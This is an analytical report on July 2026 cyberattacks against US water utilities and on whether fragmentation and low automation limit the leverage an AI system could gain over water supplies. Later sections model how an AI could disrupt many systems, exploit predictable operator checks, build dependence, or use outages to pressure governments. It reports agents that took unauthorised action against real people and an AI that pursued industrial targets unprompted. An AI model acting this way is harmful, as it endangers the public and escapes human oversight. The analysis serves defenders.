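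On 30 November Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, reported that CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months assembling tools for several manufacturers' controllers, and that its targets included American water utilities. According to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the group has moved from defacing screens to rewriting control programs and falsifying the values that operators see.

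Small Wars Journal explains that analysts read the limited damage from the July attacks in two ways. Iran may have held back to send a warning, or it may have done about as much as it could. If it held back, such a campaign could do more damage than the July attacks did. Unit 42's findings make restraint a little more likely, because a group that can falsify tank levels has options beyond a lockout. However, an intruder who can alter one controller may not be able to do it reliably at 50 sites.

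### What happened in the plants

Braham is a town of about 1,700 people north of Minneapolis. On the morning of the attack, public works staff noticed that the well supplying the water tower was malfunctioning. The mayor confirmed to CBS News that they isolated the affected equipment, restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes. NPR reports that the city asked residents to save water in the meantime, but nobody's taps ran dry.

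WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* dates the Braham attack to 13 July, two weeks before the others, but this is almost certainly wrong. IBTimes UK's *Minnesota Water Systems Targeted in 'Coordinated Cyberattack'* cites the city's own notices from 27 July, which reported the plant offline for an unknown reason at about 9.34 a.m. and said by 11.25 that the city had identified a cyberattack. FOX 9's *Several MN water facilities targeted by cyber attacks*, a local television report, also puts Braham's outage on the same Monday as those in Plymouth and South St. Paul. The 13th was also a Monday, which may explain the mistake.

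In Plymouth, the intruders interfered with equipment at two water towers and several lift stations. The city disconnected the equipment and ran the sites by hand until it could restore communications. South St. Paul lost some of its automatic controls, but its public works staff took over and customers noticed no interruption. Maple Plain also switched to manual control. It declared a local emergency, which made it easier to bring in resources, and lifted it once services were stable. The state's chief information security officer found no evidence that any of the Minnesota attacks had contaminated drinking water or interrupted its delivery. Michigan officials reported that all nine of their affected systems were operating safely, according to AP's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

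The disruption was worse in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, where a pump station failed in the early hours and the county briefly advised customers to boil their water. This is apparently the Georgia attack that CSIS graded as medium, in which intruders locked out the operators and shut down a pump station. Water pipes leak, but as long as the pressure is higher inside than outside, water only flows out. When the pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep in, so the utility has to assume that the water may be unsafe until tests show otherwise, even if the treatment plant worked perfectly.

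Similar intrusions therefore had different results. The FBI found that the damage depended on whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, which of the two models it was, what job it did and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Most of what the public knows about the individual towns comes from their own officials, who have good reason to reassure customers. But a town would struggle to hide a loss of water, so the main finding that little service was lost is probably right.

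Two earlier incidents tested manual operation at treatment plants. In Minot, North Dakota, staff found ransomware on the plant's SCADA system on 14 March 2026. The city told the FBI in a letter that staff used manual procedures for about 16 hours, until they had installed a replacement server, according to StateScoop's *Water treatment plant in North Dakota suffered ransomware attack*. The plant supplies about 80,000 people in the city and neighbouring communities. The city's public information officer confirmed in The Record's *North Dakota water treatment plant reports March ransomware attack* that the plant kept operating throughout.

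Minot's 16 hours of manual operation were a milder test than they sound. The spokesperson compared the SCADA system to a dashboard that brings the gauge readings together in one place. Staff already read the gauges by hand and had to do so more often while the system was down, but the local controllers apparently kept running the equipment. At Braham, the attack shut down the controls for the well and the treatment plant, so staff had to get the equipment itself running again. Coping without SCADA screens doesn't necessarily show that a utility could cope without its PLCs.

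Cowley Post's *Cybersecurity incident Sunday at AC water treatment plant prompts precautions* describes a similar case in Arkansas City, Kansas, in September 2024. After an attack, the city switched its treatment plant to manual operation as a precaution and reported no disruption to service.

### Storage divided by flow

How long a utility has to react depends mainly on how much it can store. If a pump stops, the time available is

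T = V / Q,

where V is the usable storage and Q is the flow that the pump no longer handles. For a water tower, V is the water above the level at which pressure becomes too low, and Q is what customers use. For a lift station, V is the empty space left in the pit, and Q is the sewage flowing in.

Braham's water tower typically holds enough for about two days. At 100 gallons per person per day, the town would use 170,000 gallons a day and have about 340,000 in the tower. During a 90-minute stoppage, it would use roughly 11,000 gallons, or 3 percent of the water in the tower. If a heatwave doubled demand, the stored water would last one day. A fire crew drawing 1,000 gallons a minute for two hours would use more than a third of it.

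A lift station has far less time. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that a round pit is 2.4 metres across, with 2 metres between the level at which the pump normally starts and the level at which sewage would overflow. The space between those levels holds about 9 cubic metres. If the station serves 1,000 people who each produce 300 litres a day, 12.5 cubic metres flow in every hour and fill that space in 43 minutes. At twice the average flow, as on a busy morning, it fills in 22 minutes, and in a storm that quadruples the flow, in 11. The sewers upstream can hold some more, but sewage may back up into basements.

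Staff can't spend all 43 minutes on repairs. If an alarm takes five minutes to reach the operator and the drive takes 25, only 13 minutes remain. The alarm may never arrive, because the PLC that runs the pump is often the one that reports its failure. In Braham, workers discovered the problem before any automatic alert reached them. False readings would be worse, since an operator who sees a normal tank level on the screen has no reason to drive out. A separate float switch with its own alarm costs little and would work in both cases.

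Lift stations also take more labour to run by hand than wells do. An operator can leave a well pump running for hours. A lift station pump in the "hand" position will empty the pit and then run dry, which can destroy it, so someone has to stop it and return before the pit fills again. If a crew needs 20 minutes for each stop, including the drive, it can look after two such stations at average flow. A city with ten of them would need five crews on duty day and night until somebody fitted temporary float switches. Plymouth managed with several stations out of action, but this was in midsummer and lasted only until communications came back.

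A pump station that feeds a district without its own water tower has almost no reserve, so pressure can fall within minutes, before anyone can drive to the site.

### The people that automation replaced

Manual fallback needs staff, and utilities install automation partly to employ fewer people. Concord, New Hampshire, runs its water treatment plant with less than half the staff it would need to run it offline, according to Jackson Keane, the plant's superintendent. In *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH's water suppliers*, he told New Hampshire Bulletin that disconnecting completely would be a huge cost and that voters would have to decide whether to pay it.

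Suppose ten people run a plant like Concord's. Without its remote and automatic controls, it would need more than 20. If the city could find no one else, each of the ten would have to work over 80 hours a week instead of 40. People can keep that up for a few days. Minot's 16 hours amounted to two ordinary shifts, and Braham's 90 minutes to less than one. No American utility in these cases had to run for weeks without its controls, so we can infer little from their success about whether one could.

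Concord's figure may overstate the need in an emergency. It appears to describe operating offline permanently, including routine work such as maintenance and paperwork that staff could put off. It also combines the loss of remote access with the loss of automation, and a plant can give up one without the other. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, serves about 135,000 people with a system that has no connection to the internet. Its utilities director told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had refused repeated advice to connect it. Staff at a plant like that have to be on site to change anything.

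Braham has now made a similar choice. *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, 2026) reports that, according to the town's mayor, the plant was off the internet and its staff was running it manually. The two people in the public works department now have to go inside the plant to adjust the treatment, and the mayor said that another employee or new security technology would strain the budget. The town lost only 90 minutes of production in the attack, but the precautions against another will take staff time every week.

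A common-mode failure would make staffing harder, because utilities usually borrow people from their neighbours. If 36 towns each needed two extra operators for a week, many of the towns that normally lend staff would need help themselves. Minnesota avoided this because its towns recovered quickly. It also had hundreds of unaffected water systems, some with operators to spare.

### Removing the shared weakness

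The simplest remedy is to take exposed controllers off the public internet, as CISA and the FBI advise, and to route any remote access through a protected gateway. The FBI also tells utilities to practise manual operation and to keep the physical switch on each PLC in the position that blocks changes to its program. Joshua Corman, a security specialist who works with water systems, also recommends mechanical protection. A valve can prevent sudden pressure changes that might burst a pipe, and a local timer can stop anyone from switching a pump on and off fast enough to burn it out. He says such devices can cost less than cybersecurity. They also work regardless of which flaw an intruder has found, so they reduce the damage from a common-mode failure even if utilities never agree to diversify their controllers.

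Utilities have been slow to take their controllers offline. CSO reports that five days after the Aliquippa attack, about 1,800 controllers of the make used there were reachable online worldwide. By 8 December 2023, after two federal alerts, the number had fallen about 10 percent, to 1,619. In July 2026 the Arkansas Rural Water Association urged its members to take exposed devices offline, but its chief executive, Chris Harris, did not know how many had done so. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people in a town of 300 can't see why Iran would be interested in them.

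In March 2023, EPA tried to make states check water systems for weaknesses of this kind. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, as did AWWA, and the agency withdrew the requirement after a federal appeals court halted it. AWWA now supports minimum requirements, but it wants an independent body to write them under EPA's oversight. A utility in western Arkansas was among the victims in July. Gus Serino, a consultant and former water engineer, thinks fixing such systems would cost fairly little and remove most of the easy targets.

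Indiana, Maryland and New York already require water systems to assess their cyber risks, and authorities knew of no July attacks in any of them. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the requirements help. If the attacks had hit 12 of the 50 states at random, there would still have been about a 43 percent chance that they missed all three.

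## Whether low automation and fragmentation limit an AI's leverage

The July intruders could command equipment in dozens of towns, but nearly everyone's taps kept running, and the attacks apparently won the intruders no money or concessions. Someone who can stop a pump can't necessarily gain anything by doing so. Fragmentation and low automation limit some kinds of power an AI system could hold over water much more than others.

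### Granted control, disruption and dependence

Granted control is control that a utility hands over on purpose, as K-water did when it let software set chemical doses at Hwaseong. An AI with this kind of control doesn't need to break in. The argument that low automation limits such an AI is that software can command only the motors and valves wired to a controller. In a village, that may be one pump and one chemical feeder, with an operator working everything else by hand.

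Disruption is the power to stop the service or make it unsafe, with or without permission. The argument that an AI would have limited power of this kind is based on fragmented ownership. The country has about 49,000 community water systems with separate pipes, passwords and staff, so somebody who stops one town's water has to start again in the next.

An AI can have leverage without threatening anyone if its owner depends on it too much to switch it off. The owner puts up with faults, price rises or unwanted behaviour because removing it would be worse. Staff who can work the valves limit this leverage, since a utility that can run its plant without the software can remove it and keep supplying water.

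Being able to disrupt service, being given control and being needed are separate kinds of leverage, and an AI can have one without the others. The July intruders could disrupt service, but no utility had trusted them with anything or needed them. The owners of the Dutch OPIR software have given it control over much of the country's water production, but they hardly depend on it because they could go back to level control.

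### How many people a remote command could reach

A rough model, which is not taken from any published source, can test how much protection low automation gives. Let sᵢ be system i's share of all the people on community water systems. Let pᵢ be the chance that someone with the right access can command that system's essential functions, such as its main pumps and disinfection, from somewhere else. Reach is then

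R = Σ sᵢ × pᵢ,

summed over all the systems. Suppose the chance is 90 percent for large systems, which serve 82 percent of the people, and 30 percent for small ones, which serve the other 18 percent. Then R = 0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.30 = 0.792, or 79 percent.

| Chance for large systems | Chance for small systems | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 79% |
| 90% | 0% | 74% |
| 90% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 30% | 46% |
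| 10% | 30% | 14% |

If no small system accepted remote commands, reach would fall by only 5 percentage points. Low automation in the villages protects the people who live there, about 13 percent of the total in the base case, but does very little for everyone else. Counting systems instead of people would be misleading, because only about 35 percent of community systems would accept remote commands on the same assumptions.

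Only the population shares are measured. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* puts the large systems' share at 84 percent of 324 million people, and the agency's *Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA) Cybersecurity Provisions* put it at 83 percent in 2024. EPA's figures for 2021 imply 79 percent. Reach stays between 77 and 80 percent with any of these shares.

The 90 and 30 percent figures are assumptions, close to the shares of Massachusetts respondents that apparently had SCADA. But SCADA may only monitor a plant, or may work only from inside the building. Cedar Rapids supplies 135,000 people from a system with no internet connection. Ninety percent is therefore probably too high, and this input matters most because each 10-point change in it moves reach by about 8 points. A better estimate would require asking a few hundred large utilities what someone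 could do from outside the plant.

Reach is also an upper limit, since it assumes the AI already has the access it needs at every system. Security flaws are one way to get that access. According to Legis1's account of the Congressional Research Service's report on the July attacks, 97 water systems with critical or high-risk flaws serve about 26.6 million people, an average of 274,000 each. Among systems serving 3,300 people or fewer, 97 of average size would supply about 55,000 people in total. The 97 systems with flaws serve 8 percent of all community-system customers, though not every flaw gives access to the pumps, and some may give access only to the office network.

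Such concentration is the main objection to relying on fragmentation, but it also helps defenders. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a commentary by Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, describes a Senate bill that would set tiered security standards and spend $600 million a year on the sector. Divided equally among all community systems, that would be about $12,000 each a year, but if only the 4,500 or so large systems shared it, each would get about $133,000, enough to employ a specialist. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* explains that federal policy already tends to impose requirements on larger systems and offer help to smaller ones. But Kramer and colleagues write that even the larger systems have not adopted advanced protections used in aviation and finance.

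### Permission is scarcer than remote access

The model includes equipment that anyone with access could control remotely. Utilities that let an AI control such equipment are much rarer than utilities that have it. None of the 49 large utilities in Rapp and colleagues' survey had AI in full-scale continuous use. If the sample were random, that result would be compatible with a true share of up to about 6 percent. If 6 percent of large systems and no small ones let a learned model control essential equipment, its reach with the utilities' permission would be 5 percent instead of 79 percent.

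That estimate could be too low, since the survey is old and may have missed some systems. But the gap is so large that even if the estimate is off by a good deal, an AI in the United States today could gain far more reach by breaking into systems than by being trusted with them.

Fragmentation helps to explain the gap. Ten Dutch companies could put most of their country's water under predictive control within about a decade, whereas thousands of American boards would each have to make the same decision, many of them for systems where the savings wouldn't cover the upkeep.

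A few organisations, such as large owners and SCADA hosts, could still grant an AI permission for many systems at once. An AI's leverage depends partly on the number of separate decisions, which can fall much faster than the number of water systems.

### Keeping many systems down

A break-in affects customers only if it lasts longer than the stored water. If a system serves n people, has enough water stored for a time T and needs a time D to restore its equipment, the loss of service is n × (D − T), or zero when D is less than T. Braham needed 90 minutes and had about two days of water in its tower, so it lost nothing. A city of 300,000 people with 12 hours of storage would also lose nothing if its crews needed six hours. If they needed 36, its people would each go without water for a day. (The city is invented.)

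An intruder who wanted lasting leverage would have to keep breaking into new systems as staff recovered the old ones. The average number of systems down at any moment equals successful break-ins per day times the average recovery time in days. In Minnesota, the intruders disrupted 36 systems in two days, or 18 a day. If they continued at that pace and every town recovered in 90 minutes, about one system would be down at a time. Keeping 1,000 systems down would take 16,000 break-ins a day, and if each town disconnected its equipment after recovering, the intruder would run out of community systems in about three days.

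The result depends heavily on recovery time. If each system took a week to recover, 143 break-ins a day would keep 1,000 systems down. Braham's 90-minute recovery may be unusually quick, and an intruder could slow repairs by damaging equipment. A burst main or failed pump takes time to replace, as New Hampshire Bulletin points out, and suppliers may not have enough spare pumps if many towns need them in the same week.

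Shared controllers make the first day of an attack worse, but they can also speed up the response. If the fix is to unplug a modem, every utility with that controller can do it the same afternoon they are told. Getting them to act is difficult. EPA (2026) and other agencies issued their warning in April, but intruders still found many exposed controllers in July.

Once crews had started disconnecting equipment, an intruder could keep control of systems only by breaking things, hiding well enough that staff didn't notice, or finding towns with nobody to send.

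### What cheap AI labour changes

Small systems have had some protection because they have hardly been worth a skilled intruder's time. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt on one system takes a specialist a week and costs $5,000. That would be 9 cents per person at the average large system, which serves about 55,000 people, and almost $4 per person at the average small system, which serves about 1,300. Attempts on all 45,000 small systems would cost $225 million.

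AI could make this far cheaper. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests AI models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for practice attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a long run on a simulated company network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $85 each, attempts on all 45,000 small systems would cost about $3.8 million.

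These prices are for attempts, and none of the four models completed the simulated attack. A real attacker would also need a way into the network, which the test provides at the start. Even so, the labour cost of an attack may soon stop protecting small towns. Tisdale argued in testimony to a House subcommittee that adversaries were already exploiting rural America "one rural water system at a time".

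Cheap labour doesn't change the national total much, because large systems were already worth attacking. Even if every small system became reachable, the model's total would rise only from 79 to 92 percent. But small towns that attackers would otherwise ignore could become targets, and their utilities are the least likely to have anyone watching the network.

### The break-in at Monterrey

Attackers have already used commercial AI against a water utility. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intrusion at the utility that provides water and drainage to the Monterrey metropolitan area in Mexico. Dragos examined more than 350 files left from the attack, mostly scripts that AI had written. Gambit Security had recovered the files while investigating break-ins at several Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026.

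The unidentified attackers used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse stolen data. They got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that connects the office network to the industrial equipment. Nobody had told it to look for industrial systems, but within hours it had identified what the server was, classified it as a valuable target and looked for a way through. It read the manufacturer's documentation and ran an automated password-guessing attack. The attack failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attackers reached the control system.

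The attackers had apparently shown no previous interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* explains that this matters because far more criminals break into office networks than into control systems, and an AI that points out the control system could lead some of these criminals to target it. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* agrees that more attackers could now pursue such targets and that utilities would have less time to respond, but adds that AI-enabled attacks are "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated".

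Dragos also found that the AI used well-known techniques and brought no new ability to manipulate industrial equipment. This finding is easier to believe because Dragos has a reason to stress the danger: it sells tools for detecting intruders in control networks and recommends that utilities buy such tools. The head of another security company said in WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* that AI lowers the barrier for attackers "almost to zero", although one password was still enough of a barrier in Monterrey.

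Monterrey has one water utility for a metropolitan area of more than five million people, so a successful intrusion could have affected all of them. Water service in most large American metropolitan areas is fragmented among many systems, so an intruder in one system would usually have reached only part of the area.

### Tests on simulated control systems

AISI's tests show how quickly models have improved at this sort of task. One of its ranges simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers models released up to February 2026, the newest models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview also failed to finish. It got stuck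 in the office-like parts of the network, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

A newer version of the same model then completed the range in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. Other developers have released stronger models since, so the best success rate is now probably higher than three in ten.

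The ranges are easier to attack than a real utility because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. A real intruder would also have to understand the particular plant, including which pumps someone has switched to manual control. But thousands of small utilities have no security staff, and they may closely resemble an undefended range.

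A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. AISI estimated in July that the best downloadable models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. One downloadable model, Kimi K3, can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once somebody has given it access, according to the British and American government assessment quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

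Defenders can use the same abilities. Working with Anthropic, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant in far less time than a human expert would have needed. AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* reports that the laboratory hopes to release its tool publicly. Such a tool could help a state find its weakest large systems cheaply, but each utility would still have to fix the problems found in its own system.

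In all of these cases, people had directed the AI to attack something, but an AI may not always need such direction. AISI has disclosed that during a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The disclosure doesn't mention water utilities, but it weakens the assumption that only human attackers will seek this kind of access.

### Advice that operators follow

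An AI that only recommends actions, with no direct path to the equipment, still controls the plant in practice if operators nearly always accept its recommendations. Neither manual valves nor a disconnected network would prevent that.

Suppose a dosing model makes one recommendation an hour. A jar test can take most of an hour, so an operator can't check them all. If the operator checks one in 20, chosen at random, a single bad recommendation has a 95 percent chance of getting through. The chance that every bad recommendation gets through falls to 36 percent if there are 20 of them (0.95²⁰) and about 8 percent if there are 50. The operator would probably miss a single bad dose but catch at least one in a long campaign.

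This assumes that the checks are random and that a check always exposes a bad recommendation. If an operator runs the jar test at eight every morning, the model can predict when its recommendations need to be right. Random checks would limit this kind of influence considerably and cost no more than regular ones. Independent turbidity meters would also catch some of what the operator misses.

AI advice may matter more for management decisions than for chemical doses. Managers also ask AI which equipment to buy, whether to renew a contract and how many operators they need. A system that recommended connecting more pumps, or dropping the annual practice of manual operation, could lead a utility to grant it control and later to depend on it. Each recommendation might look sensible, and some would save money.

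Fragmentation gives little protection against biased advice if many utilities consult the same model. Thousands of boards would still decide separately, but could all be working from the same advice. Even an accidental bias in the model would be enough to push them in one direction. The remaining protection is that boards take months to approve a purchase, which gives engineers, regulators and customers time to object.

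### Thin staffing and the cost of removal

An understaffed utility has a reason to hand more of its work to software, and each task it hands over can make the software harder to remove. Concord's plant already depends heavily on ordinary automation and runs with less than half the staff it would need if that automation were offline.

The cost of removing an AI roughly limits the leverage it could get from a utility's dependence on it. Suppose a plant like Concord's needed ten more people to run without its automatic and remote controls, at $90,000 each, or $900,000 a year in total. An owner who expected the software to cause more trouble than that would do better to remove it, provided the plant could find and train the ten people. That would take months, during which the software would give the AI more leverage than the yearly figure suggests.

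However, most of that money would go toward replacing PLCs, timers and communications, which a utility can keep if it removes a learned model. K-water expects to save an average of about $45,000 a year per plant on chemicals, which is roughly what it would lose by returning to conventional dosing, apart from any extra staff time. Large utilities already commonly depend on automation, but dependence on AI in particular seems slight because a simpler method can usually replace it.

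This could change if the people who know the simpler method leave. Suppose a town's only operator retires and an AI agent takes over the records, chemical orders and routine decisions. After five years, no one in the town would know which valves stick or why the pump setting changed in winter. Removing the agent would then mean finding a new operator and rebuilding that knowledge, perhaps during a breakdown. Hodges, Alabama, got through a similar loss because a qualified person was nearby.

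Operator licensing slows this down, but one certified person could be responsible on paper for many towns' water systems while software runs them day to day. Small utilities are also the most likely to need outside help removing faulty or hostile software. John Boisvert, who runs Pennichuck Water in New Hampshire, told New Hampshire Bulletin that CISA's support can be crucial to small operators and that he was worried about cuts to it.

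Low automation limits a utility's dependence on AI only while its staff keep the skills to run the system manually. A utility that adopts AI can keep it easier to remove by practising manual operation every year, writing down what its operator knows and keeping the old controls working. For a small system, much of this takes staff time rather than money, and it has little staff time to spare.

### What an outage could buy

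An AI that stopped the water in several large cities would cause serious harm, but it wouldn't necessarily gain obedience or resources. A water utility has pumps, a modest bank balance and a stock of chemicals. It has little computing power to hand over, and its managers can't change national policy.

A national government can offer far more than a town can, and attacks on water systems can put pressure on it even if it runs none of them. This weakens the argument that having thousands of separate owners limits an AI's leverage. Separate ownership makes it harder to break into every system, but somebody who wanted a concession from Washington wouldn't have to negotiate with each town, and breaking into the systems of a few large cities might be enough.

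The pressure could build quickly. New Hampshire Bulletin describes an exercise at Dartmouth College this spring in which health workers, security specialists and emergency staff responded to a simulated loss of water around Hanover and Lebanon. Malcolm Schongalla, an emergency physician who helped organise it, was surprised by how quickly participants had to make consequential decisions, and with how little information. Hospitals need water to sterilise instruments, fight fires and sometimes control the temperature. Without it, they might have to postpone surgery or turn patients away.

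Pressure like this might lead officials to accept a demand, but utilities would also send every available crew to restore service. If crews can bring the water back in a day or two by disconnecting equipment and running it by hand, officials have good reason to refuse and wait. They would also find it hard to believe that giving in would end the attack, because the intruder could keep its access.

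An intruder that uses its access also tends to lose it. Braham, for example, took its plant off the internet after July. A demonstration in ten cities might convince a government that the threat was real, but it would also show engineers which controller to disconnect in every other city. An intruder that stayed hidden would keep its access but could not use it to bargain. Disconnecting controllers protects utilities less than it could, because they were slow to take exposed controllers offline after the Aliquippa attack.

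An attacker may not need anyone to comply, however. Corman, the security specialist, has told Congress that China might disrupt American utilities to distract the country during an invasion of Taiwan. An AI system could benefit from a similar distraction. It would need governments and engineers to be busy with water for only a few days, and it wouldn't matter if they then restored every system and never reconnected the pumps. Manual operation and stored water would shorten such a crisis, and in many towns prevent it, but fragmentation would do little to protect the large cities where an attacker would presumably start.
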